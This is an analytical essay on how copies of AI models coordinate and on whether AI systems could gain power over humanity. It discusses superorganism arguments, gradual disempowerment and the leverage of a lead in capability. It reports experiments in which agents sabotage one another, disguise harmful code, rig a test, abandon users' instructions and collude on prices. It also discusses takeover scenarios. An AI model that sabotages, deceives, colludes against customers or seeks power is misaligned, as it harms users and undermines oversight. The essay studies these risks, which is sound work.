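Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, but they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs and locked one another's accounts, and some disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

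The researchers ran this test 120 times with each of several models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the agents never settled. Agents made peace when they realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. In several Mythos 5 runs, they agreed to test which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks. Even then, the agent writing in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

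Having the same mind didn't prevent these fights. Mythos 5's better results suggest that some models are good at settling conflicts, which is different from not having them. The truces were also bad for the users whose instructions the losing agents abandoned.

### Shared information and coordinated action

Copies with the same goal can still fail to coordinate if they know different things. Two copies of a doctor who both want to save a patient may prescribe drugs that are dangerous together, because neither has seen the other's notes.

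Sotala expected copies to be good at sharing what they know. People misunderstand each other partly because they attach different ideas to the same word, but copies would start with the same ideas. Digital minds could also send one another far more information than anyone can speak or read in the same time. But a copy would still have to recognize which of its facts the others need, and the others would have to take those facts seriously.

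Anthropic tested this with groups of four instances of one model, which had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The evidence all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each also had facts of its own, which together favoured the right one. A single instance with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 were right about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models were right only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, worse than chance. Groups of people make the same mistake of talking mostly about what everyone already knows.

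Copies with the same goals and information may still choose actions that don't fit together. If thirty copies must divide thirty jobs among themselves, and each picks the job that seems most important, they'll all pick the same one. If they choose at random, they'll cover about 19 on average. To cover all thirty, they need something like a shared list where each copy can mark the job it has taken.

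Something similar happened when Anthropic started a team of thirty agents at the same time and asked them to build a computer game. Eighteen of them each created a separate workspace for their code and named it "mvp-game-loop". In another test, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

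Identical reasoning can even keep copies from cooperating when cooperation would benefit all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played the game repeatedly and could talk between rounds, they all settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same time. Their similarity didn't lead them to cooperate, though a mind that knew it was playing against its copies might have done so, reasoning that they would choose as it did.

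### Shulman's argument for superorganisms

Emulations are the harder case for Sotala's claim about cooperation, because they would inherit human selfishness. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that economic competition would favour emulations that put the group first. He called the seven-page paper "a very brief sketch", but each step of the argument leads to the next.

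The argument starts with productivity. An owner could save an emulation when it is most rested and interested, start a copy from that save for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Suppose an emulated translator translates 1,000 words in the first hour after a good night's sleep, but averages 400 words an hour over a whole day, including sleep. Starting a fresh copy every hour would produce 2.5 times as much on the same computer. For a job that needed preparation, the owner could have one copy read the background material and then save that copy as a new starting point.

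This works well only if the emulations accept deletion, since selfish ones would try to escape. Shulman thought some people already have suitable attitudes. He cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone with the first view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, if a copy from the night before survives. Others might be willing to die for a cause, as some soldiers are.

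The survey is weak support, as Shulman partly admits. Its question was about a copy that replaces the original, whereas the deleted translator leaves behind copies it would never have become. But he adds a clever argument that even a selfish emulation would want unselfish copies. If A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both, A has a reason to train each to care about the other as much as itself, because that makes A's wishes most likely to come true.

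Shulman next argues that a group could produce any number of workers with the same stable loyalties. It could test one saved emulation exhaustively, in staged situations and by examining its software directly. Every copy would then begin with the motives the group had tested. Experience might change those motives later, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time.

Once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, even a slightly more productive lineage of emulations can displace its competitors. Shulman expected superorganisms to do this in an unregulated market and make up most of the emulation population. They could also earn more from their own improvements. An ordinary emulation with a valuable new skill might copy itself until wages collapsed, but the members of a superorganism could agree to limit their copying without needing a court to enforce the agreement.

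A government could ban superorganisms, but it would fall behind countries that allowed them. Shulman borrows Hanson's idea that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. If two countries' economies started out equal, and one doubled every four weeks while the other doubled every eight, the first would be about 90 times larger after a year.

Superorganisms also have an advantage in war. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. If that population consists of selfish individuals, the 90 per cent chance of death should deter them. A superorganism could treat the losses as another round of deletion and replace its dead members as it built new computers. Recovery would require tenfold growth, or a little over three doublings, so at four weeks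 per doubling it might take about three months.

The example simplifies by assuming that the attacker knows how much of its society will survive, and that its economy can grow as fast after the war as before. It also includes only two powers. A third power that stayed out of the war would find the winner easiest to attack just afterward, when it had a tenth of its former strength.

Shulman's last step is about enforcement. A ruler has to worry that soldiers will refuse orders and guards will take bribes, but a superorganism could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal emulation and regularly replace them with fresh ones. It could even assign a separate copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman thought such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny.

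The same method could enforce treaties. Suppose two states that distrust each other, each run by its own superorganism, agree to stop developing a dangerous technology. Their inspection teams could include copies from both sides, and each member could raise the alarm on its own. Members would be allowed to send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide codes in them. The team would also regularly return to its saved state, forgetting what it had seen. Each state could then admit inspectors without fearing that they would leak its secrets. More states could join until the treaty covered the world.

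Shulman concludes that emulations would make a singleton easier to form than people might expect. But only the military route ends with one superorganism in charge. This last route ends with a treaty among several superorganisms, none of which needs to have defeated the others. That arrangement would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, but no single system would dominate.

### Hanson's reply

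Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He agreed that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", and thought keeping their values the same could be expensive.

Hanson's broadest argument comes from history. Both evolution and human institutions have produced strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of one animal's brain share values more than the members of its species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. If shared values were easy to produce and coordination depended on them, larger units should have become more united than they are. Many other things affect coordination, and he pointed out that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. The groups of agents that failed to pool their facts are an example.

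Hanson suspected that Shulman thought of a mind's values as a small file that a large system could easily store in all its parts. Hanson doubted that anyone could separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. As the parts adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and someone would have to keep finding and correcting the differences. Language models partly fit both views. An owner can give every instance the same page of instructions, but a model's general tendencies come from training and are spread through billions of numbers.

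Hanson also objected that short-lived copies would stop learning. Suppose one copy has spent years as an accountant and scores 90 out of 100 at accounting but 30 at nursing, while another has become a nurse and has the opposite scores. A third has divided its time and scores 65 at both. The third has the best average, so a superorganism that kept only one version might choose it and end up with mediocre accountants and nurses. Hanson saw no easy way to merge the two specialists into a single mind with both skills. He also thought evolution and culture had already made people fairly good at loyal teamwork, so pushing emulations further in that direction would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

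Most of the gains from coordination at work could come from ordinary property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Hanson noted that farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from copies of other people, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

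Finally, he argued that even if Shulman was right about the benefits, organizations would become only somewhat larger, and that nothing in the argument showed they would grow until one covered the world. He added a note the same day conceding that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that they could coordinate a bit better as a result. He saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

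Hanson is convincing about the workplace. If emulations can accept their terms before they exist, an employer can use the peak-state method with an enforceable contract and doesn't need devoted followers. But no authority above two sovereign states can enforce a contract between them. Shulman's examples of war and treaties involve this situation, and Hanson's reply doesn't discuss the inspection teams, which are the most original part of Shulman's argument.

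The historical pattern is also a weaker guide than Hanson suggests, because no firm or nation has been able to save a loyal member and restore that person every morning. But Shulman's scheme relies on the first round of testing. If the testers miss a disloyal motive in the saved emulation, every soldier and inspector made from it will have the same motive, which is more dangerous than having a few traitors in a human army.

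Their sharpest disagreement is about how long a copy should live. A copy that lives for an hour keeps its values but loses what it learns, while one that lives for years learns a lot but may come to want different things. The group could save new starting points as its workers learned, but it would have to test each one again, a burden that Hanson expected to grow with size. Language models have made the choice easier. Every session of a model normally starts from the same weights, so what happens in one session doesn't alter the next. Agents can also leave written notes for their successors, which preserve some of what they learned, though probably less than a human specialist retains from experience.

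Shulman therefore makes it plausible that copy clans would be large and unusually loyal, but doesn't show how large. His argument also depends on conditions that might never exist, including cheap emulations and almost unlimited competition among them.

### Joining minds together

Copies might avoid the problem of specialization by merging. Sotala and Valpola (2012) called this mind coalescence, in which two minds connect so closely that they more or less become one. A coalesced accountant and nurse could, in principle, use both sets of skills, and they would have less reason to worry about each other's loyalty because they would no longer be fully separate. In his survey article, Sotala also mentions a less complete form, in which members of a superorganism exchange thoughts directly and strengthen their unity without giving up their separate minds.

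Sotala had doubted since at least 2009 that emulations would remain individuals. In a mailing list message that year, *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, he noted that most discussions of upload societies assumed they would, as Hanson did when he treated each copy in an "upload family" as an independent person. Sotala asked whether this assumption was realistic in the long term, though it was an obvious starting point because existing societies consist of individuals.

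Coalescence faces the same obstacle as the transfer of skills, since each mind would have to learn to interpret the other's signals. Copies that separated recently should find this easiest, but they also have the least to teach each other. A merged mind could disagree with itself, as people do when they can't decide between two plans. Coalescence could therefore produce one very large agent, but the lists give little reason to expect this soon.

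### When teams of agents do better

Nobody can test Shulman's claims on emulations, but companies now give common tasks to hundreds or thousands of instances of one language model. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and their compiler could build a version of the Linux operating system. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that 10,000 of its agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in 88 hours. The article adds that outside mathematicians would now review the paper. The agents' time amounts to 880,000 hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one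 agent.

These results don't show whether teamwork helped, because the same number of agents might have done as well separately. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compares teams directly with agents working alone. Each team had a shared folder for its findings and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, a team solved as many tasks as four times that number of agents working alone, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. In another test, the agents had to write the smallest possible program for recognizing handwritten digits. A team of four produced a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 bytes for the best human solution.

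The teams did well because one agent's discovery could help all the others while they were still working. When the agents had little computing power, or no clear way to measure their progress, agents working separately could do better, because a team then spent effort on messages that might lead everyone in the wrong direction.

Anthropic's search for security flaws shows how easy it is to exaggerate the benefits of coordination. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents working separately found only 21. But the team produced about four times as much text and could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the parts of the code assigned to the separate agents. Within those parts, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws for the same amount of work. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using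 both methods might work best.

### What it takes to keep a thousand agents together

Mathematical proof suits teams because agents can divide it into many pieces and a computer can check each one. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its agents' early attempts had failed. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose platform helped the agents succeed, they had lost track of the state of the work and repeated what others had done. The platform linked every statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so agents could look up which pieces were ready to work on. Dozens of agents then finished the proof in 11 days, after proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

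According to Anthropic's report on the run, the agents also checked one another's statements. Because they shared goals, they did not need to guard against cheating, but they could still make mistakes.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a second attempt, with 1,000 agents, no specialized platform and no researcher directing the work. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The team took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the first run's time, wrote a third as much text and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

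The comparison favors the larger team, which had a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier run and a list of 59 milestones to prove on the way to the theorem. But it shows that a thousand copies can organize themselves for more than a day with fairly ordinary tools. Their unity came from Anthropic, which chose the goal, appointed the lead and provided the database. Its software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, with encouragement to keep going.

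The database mattered because direct conversation becomes impractical in a large group. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs. If each agent sent every other a message of 100 words, each would have about 100,000 words to read, the length of a novel. Reading takes computation for a language model, and Anthropic observes that passing context to another agent takes about as much work as acting on it. Hardware can also be a limit. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

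Tasks are harder to share when their parts depend heavily on one another. When Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, every game was bad. Agents running older models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided such conflicts, but only because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had agents that shared files and still combined most of their work successfully. Results were similar whether the researchers appointed a chief executive, assigned roles or let the agents form their own teams.

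### Copies that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves everybody, with teams in which the agents use the same model but each works for a different person. It also reviews earlier research, including a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues of the many ways in which teams of agents fail. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps had to happen in order. Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that one agent often did as well as a team built from a single model.

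In one of their tests, four to sixteen researchers shared a budget that was too small to run all the AI jobs overnight. Teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when they could send messages and 7 per cent when they could not. The coordinator achieved 64 per cent.

Larger teams did less. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams averaged fewer than two active members and the smaller ones between two and three. This resembles Olson's problem, but the agents weren't necessarily being selfish. It looks more as if none of them took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent improved the results at every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank the jobs by value, the teams of four and eight did better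 than the coordinator.

In another test, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic. The facts about some patients arrived over several calls. In 80 per cent of the cases in which an Opus 5 team missed such a patient's deadline, some agent had all the facts by the end, but the team failed to act on them. Clearer instructions about booking raised the team's success rate across all the clinic tests from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. For group orders, such as a shared meal, Paliskara and colleagues found a simpler remedy: stopping an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages.

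The remedies for these failures were often simple and sometimes made the team better than a single agent, so the failures don't show that copies are bad at coordination in general. But each remedy came from outside, as a lead, a rule or a statement of priorities.

Agents with different employers can also cooperate when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents watched one another's public prices and matched them to the penny.

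This weakens the assumption that copies working for rival companies will behave as rivals. If 500 companies all use the same model to set their prices, customers may pay as though they were buying from one company, even if nobody gave the copies a common goal. But the agents in the experiment were still serving their own employers, and each employer profited. A price agreement like this makes the sellers richer at their customers' expense, but it doesn't give the copies any money or aims of their own.

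## Do the advantages give AI as a group power over humanity?

AIs could come to outweigh humanity even if they never act together. Bakers with better ovens can put the old bakeries out of business while competing fiercely with one another. The lists of 2010 to 2012 never set out the case for such a group advantage step by step, but we can reconstruct it from four premises:

1. One digital mind can outperform one human.
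2. Digital minds can become very numerous.
3. Minds that think better gain control of resources and force.
4. The main conflict is between AIs and humans, rather than among AIs or among people who use AIs.

If all four premises are true, AIs as a group would have power over humanity. The premise about conflict is easy to overlook. Suppose AIs control 60 per cent of the world's resources and people control 40 per cent. If all the AIs side against people, people are outmatched. But if both groups split evenly between two rival alliances, each alliance has 30 per cent from AIs and 20 per cent from people, and neither is fighting humanity.

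The lists give many reasons to believe that digital minds could be capable and numerous, but much less information about how those minds would turn their abilities into control, or about who would be fighting whom.

### Advantages of the right kind

Danaher noticed part of this gap in 2013. His post for IEET sets out a "doomsday argument" that creating any AI above human level would likely lead to doom, because such an AI would probably be vastly more powerful than people and have goals that conflict with theirs. The Decisive Advantage Thesis supports only the claim about power. Without that power, an AI with hostile goals would be no more worrying than a hostile person.

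Danaher also connected the thesis to the intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one. Such an explosion requires a decisive advantage at designing machines in particular. Human designers can build computers but have not set off an explosion by themselves.

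An advantage may therefore support one of these arguments without supporting the other. Danaher saw roughly how cooperation might support the doomsday argument and how self-improvement might support the explosion argument, but he thought both links needed more work. For example, a mind that could rewrite itself but had no money or machinery might start an explosion without having power over anyone. A million ordinary digital minds that ran the banks and power stations would be very powerful even if none of them improved.

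He also wondered whether cooperation among AIs would be as simple as Sotala suggested, because self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine, and even ants in a colony don't cooperate perfectly.

The doomsday argument concerns a single entity, which has one set of goals and uses all its power to pursue them. If we replace the entity with millions of AIs, no single AI has to be vastly powerful, which makes the argument easier to accept. But the AIs' goals may then conflict with one another as well as with ours, so the argument needs a reason why the AIs would use their combined power against people.

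### Workers and owners

Digital minds already outperform human experts on some tasks, such as choosing AI experiments. Li and Bye estimate that agents running the most capable models on the chips planned for 2025 to 2027 could work as many hours as 4 to 20 per cent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. To match the output of all human workers, each agent would have to do between five and 25 hours of human work per hour. Agents running a cheaper model on the same chips could work as many hours as about 8 billion employees, so chip owners have to choose between more minds and better ones.

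But a group can do most of the work without being in charge. Factory workers outnumber the owner and make everything the factory sells, but the owner decides what they make.

### Apes and humans

Muehlhauser and Salamon compare humans to apes to suggest that superior minds end up in charge. If machines greatly surpass people, we may be like the apes who watched humans invent fire, farming, writing, science, guns and planes and take over the planet. We could no more negotiate with such machines than chimpanzees can negotiate with us.

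Humans took over the planet while fighting one another. The farmers and loggers who cleared the apes' forests worked for rival companies and countries, and few of them were hostile to apes. The comparison with apes therefore shows that one group can displace another without a leader, a plan or even hostility. It doesn't support the idea of a single winner, because no one person or nation displaced the apes.

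Human history also suggests that ability can take a long time to lead to control. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Before then, people had roughly the brains we have now, but they lived in small bands and left most of the apes' forests standing. Intelligence gave humans control of the planet only after they had built up knowledge, tools and large populations. Digital minds might gain control much faster, since they can start with everything people have written down and built.

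The comparison with apes and humans is weakest where AI depends on people. People design AIs, shape their goals through training, own the chips that run them and could use one AI against another. Apes never had this kind of control over humans. The comparison gives a good idea of what might happen after people lose this control, but it doesn't explain how they would lose it.

### Power to act and power over people

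The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that more power for AIs doesn't necessarily mean less for humans. He distinguishes "power-to", the ability to do things, from "power-over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power-to can grow without anyone losing power. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients.

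The usual argument that AIs will seek power is about power-to, the ability to achieve goals. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals may all want them. It doesn't follow that they will want power-over, the ability to rule people. Bales shows that a simple argument from AI power to human powerlessness works only by switching between these two meanings.

One better argument is that people could lose because of how AIs acquire resources, since land that one party takes is no longer available to others. A second is that people could lose because of what AIs do with their power, such as changing the environment to suit machines. Bales thinks both depend a lot on how demanding the AIs' goals are. A stock-trading system that has to advise on one trade within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever,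 might never have enough.

Bales briefly notes that many AIs that each want only a little might together leave people with too little. He mostly sets interactions among AIs aside because they would need a separate paper. But this case is probably the most important one for a group advantage, because it requires neither a greedy AI nor an agreement among AIs.

AIs that wanted human labour might also find that force wasn't worthwhile. A weak AI couldn't force people to work, while a very strong one could do the work better itself and would have little to fear from them. Coercion makes sense only between these extremes, in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Even there, paying people might be cheaper, because people under attack would fight back with the help of any AIs they still controlled. People have less protection against AIs that want land or energy, since those AIs may have no use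 for human workers.

People could also lose influence while living well. Bales imagines AIs that build a civilization across the galaxy and leave humans in charge of most of the Earth. People would have no say in most of what happened in that civilization, but their daily lives might be better than ours.

Bales concludes that the case for radical human disempowerment is fairly strong if we accept the assumptions of writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expect AIs with vast abilities and unlimited ambitions, but he finds those assumptions speculative. He also takes for granted that AIs will seek and gain substantial power, because he asks only what would follow if they did.

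### Companies and states

People are used to dealing with agents more powerful than themselves, having lived alongside banks, armies and churches for centuries. Bach objected that AGI would only make such organizations stronger.

Sotala granted that organizations have some of a digital mind's advantages, such as being able to correct individual errors through methods like peer review. But working in a group creates new errors, such as groupthink, in which members agree too readily. An organization also can't design new mental modules for its staff.

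These limits apply to organizations made up of humans. A company can now use AI to think faster, and can run a thousand copies of its best AI analyst. In 2026, AIs mostly work inside companies and governments, whose power grows as the AIs improve.

This answer gives more reason to think that organizations will keep their power than that the people in them will. If a company has ten directors and 10,000 AI agents, its power still belongs to people as long as the directors understand what the agents are doing and can overrule them. But Sotala has also described an AI that officially only advises a company, where nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring its advice because it has never been wrong. The directors could still reject the advice, but in practice the AI runs the company.

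### Who would be fighting whom

For now, conflicts involving AI mostly have people on both sides. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone. For example, an accountant who uses AI may take clients from one who doesn't, in what at first looks like ordinary competition between two people. If the AI's tendencies shape the work more than the accountant's values do, and such teams keep winning, more and more work will reflect values that no person chose.

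If several AIs had conflicting goals, perhaps people could play them off against one another. Bales thinks this is possible in a world with no dominant AI. In *AI risk model*, Sotala (2016) was doubtful. He couldn't see why people wouldn't simply be "caught in the crossfire", and thought superintelligent AIs were more likely to manipulate people than the other way round. It would also be hard to predict how AIs would react to one another. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, fairly simple trading programs made American share prices plunge within minutes by responding to each other's trades.

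Rivalry between strong powers can help or harm a weaker party. In the nineteenth century, Siam kept its independence partly by playing Britain and France against each other, although it lost territory to both. In much of Africa, rivalry between the same two powers helped speed up conquest. A weaker party seems to do better if it has something the rivals want and can understand what they are doing. People might meet both conditions at first, but they would find it harder to follow events as the AIs became faster and more capable.

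The argument therefore doesn't need the premise that AIs and humans are the two sides of the main conflict. Apes lost their forests even though humans mostly fought other humans. AIs could displace people in the same way unless someone powerful enough to protect people chose to do so. Some AIs might, especially if their developers had trained them to. They would only need to deter others from harming people, not defeat every other AI.

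### Sotala's later routes to power

Sotala surveyed the advantages in 2012 but did not explain in any detail how they would lead to control. In a 2016 blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, he described four ways in which AIs might gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Three are sudden: a hardware overhang, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. The fourth is a gradual transfer of power to AIs as they take over more of society's work.

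He wanted to answer critics who said that the danger depended on a long chain of events. If a disaster requires five events and each has an 80 per cent chance of following the one before, the disaster has only a 33 per cent chance of happening. But if there are four independent routes to disaster, each with a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leads there is 59 per cent:

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

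Sotala's routes are not independent. He says that they could combine, and a hardware overhang could help start a speed explosion. None of the sudden routes can begin unless people learn to build general AI. Having several routes makes the danger more likely than any one of them would, but by less than this calculation suggests.

AIs could gain power gradually, without a breakthrough. Companies replace workers with machines to save money or improve quality. As machines take over the simpler tasks, the remaining jobs require flexibility, which gives people more reason to develop AI that can do many different things. Even if each company makes a sensible decision, society may end up with AIs in charge of large parts of it. Sotala warned that the AIs might not "remain docile forever".

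In 2018, Sotala added a lower threshold in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. He defined a "major strategic advantage" as any superiority, technological or otherwise, great enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, meaning serious damage to human well-being around the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI could have this advantage without being able to conquer the world, or even to survive the disaster it caused.

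An AI might need only one or two "crucial capabilities", such as skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear arsenal could already start a world war. The ability an AI would need also depends on the defences it faced. A new virus, for example, is much less dangerous if doctors can quickly make a vaccine.

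Under Sotala's lower threshold, a terrorist group that could kill ten million people would have a major strategic advantage, but it would still be far weaker than humanity as a whole. The threshold therefore gives us more reason to worry about AI but doesn't show that AIs as a group would have an advantage over humanity.

Rivalry among AIs could also increase the danger. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of seizing power today, but only a 2 per cent chance if it waits, because a stronger AI may act first. If it cares only about seizing power, it should try today, even though it will very likely fail. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many AIs reason this way and do enormous damage before people contain them.

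In another of his scenarios, "the gradual takeover", companies, governments and individuals hand over tasks until AIs make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but too much depends on the AIs, which also provide people with a good living. No AI has to escape, because people have economic reasons to give it freedom.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a similar idea in 2025. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their civilization even if AI improved only step by step and no AIs conspired against them. Machines would outcompete people in almost every role, including making decisions, creating art and keeping people company.

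Employers and governments now have reasons to look after people because they depend on people's work and taxes. If machines supply both, those reasons weaken. Culture may change too. A society whose beliefs stopped people from working or raising children used to decline, but a society run by machines could keep producing goods whatever its people believed. These changes could reinforce one another, since people who are no longer needed at work may find it harder to influence the state.

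People might keep their legal rights even as AIs gain power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company through which AIs could act, answers this worry by arguing that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But these rights give people little control if they can't understand the choices. If AIs write the laws, advise the politicians and explain the results to voters, a parliament could approve every law without really choosing any of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People delegate decisions all the time and can usually take them back. They are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to recover it.

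Critics have asked why people would lose their money as well as their jobs. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the 2025 paper, humans would still own the companies, land and computers. Suppose AIs do all the work in an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year, of which $600 billion pays for the work and $400 billion goes to the owners of land and factories. Humans would receive the $400 billion, and the AIs would also pay them rent for computers.

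| Arrangement | People receive | AIs keep |
|---|---|---|
| AIs earn no wages | $1,000 billion | Nothing |
| AIs earn wages that only just pay for their computers | $1,000 billion | Nothing |
| AIs earn wages and spend a third on computers | $600 billion | $400 billion |
| The same, with a 50 per cent tax on what is left | $800 billion | $200 billion |

The result depends on whether people let AIs own property, and competition doesn't obviously force them to. An investor can let an AI manage a company without supervision and still keep the profits. But if AIs are allowed to save, their share of property can grow. If the land and factories are worth $4,000 billion, AIs that save $200 billion a year could buy half of them in ten years, provided people were willing to sell.

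Money would also give people influence over culture, because AIs would have to produce what customers wanted. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that economic answers like this ignore where people's preferences come from. If AIs produce most of what people read and watch, they may change what people want to buy. The post is discussing a proposal to give everyone an AI that represents their interests. Such an AI could help people keep up with complicated decisions, but it might also faithfully pursue wishes that other AIs had created.

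Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People organize, vote, strike and sometimes riot. They also respond to what they expect to happen, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Fear of AI could therefore cause a political upheaval before AI itself had much effect.

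This makes a smooth decline less likely, but resistance might still fail because leaders would know that a country that restricted AI could fall behind one that didn't. However, a slow process gives people time to study it and change course, perhaps with help from AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore treats a sudden seizure of power as the more urgent problem.

The notes also question whether every human would lose power. If AIs reliably did what their owners wanted, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask them for honest advice about the danger. These people would have strong reasons to cooperate and would be few enough to do so. The notes estimate that a world in which AIs are reliable and every human still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by AIs with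 the wrong goals. This is a rough guess, but the reasoning is sensible. Competition may push the leaders to use more AI, but it gives them little reason to give up ownership or stop asking where their decisions are leading.

If the notes are right, AI could leave most people powerless without having a group advantage of its own. A few people would own the machines that did the work and would hold the power that came from them. Everyone else could no longer bargain by refusing to work, and would depend on the owners' generosity or on laws that the owners had little reason to obey.

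## Do the advantages let one system overpower all others?

An advantage that all AIs have over people doesn't help any of them against the others. Suppose two AI projects start with the optimization power of 100 and 80 skilled people. Speed, copying and the other advantages on the lists then multiply each project's power by 1,000, so the projects match 100,000 and 80,000 people. Both are far ahead of the people they used to equal, but the stronger project is still only 1.25 times as powerful as the weaker one. The factor appears in both numbers and cancels:

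(1,000 × 100) / (1,000 × 80) = 1.25

Any other factor would give the same result. The lists from 2010 to 2012 therefore can't show on their own that one AI would overpower the rest. Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to address the question.

The advantages cancel out only if rival projects have them equally. One project may get ahead of its rivals because it gains an advantage earlier, grows faster, or can stop them from having the same advantage. These all concern competition between projects, and we learn little about them by comparing a digital mind with a human brain.

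### What a lead is worth

Suppose every project doubles its capability in the same time, T, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by a time L. The rival is always where the leader was a time L ago. Since then the leader has doubled L/T times, so its advantage over the rival is:

2^(L/T)

| Time to double | Advantage with a one-week lead | Advantage with a three-month lead | Lead needed to be 10,000 times ahead |
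|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.01 | 1.2 | 13 years |
| 3 months | 1.05 | 2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 8 | 13 months |
| 1 week | 2 | about 8,000 | 3 months |

A three-month lead gives a system very little advantage if capability doubles every year, but an overwhelming one if it doubles every week. This is why people who expect a very fast takeoff often also expect a single winner.

If two AI projects grow exponentially with the same constant doubling time, the absolute gap between them widens but the ratio stays the same. Capabilities of 100 and 80 can become 100,000 and 80,000, and the leader will still be 1.25 times as capable as its rival. This creates a difficulty for the "dominance doctrine" described in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues). Its supporters expect the first country or company with superintelligence to gain overwhelming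 military power. They argue that once AIs do the research, progress will compound exponentially and any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. But for the ratio to grow, doubling times have to get shorter, or the leader's has to be shorter than everyone else's.

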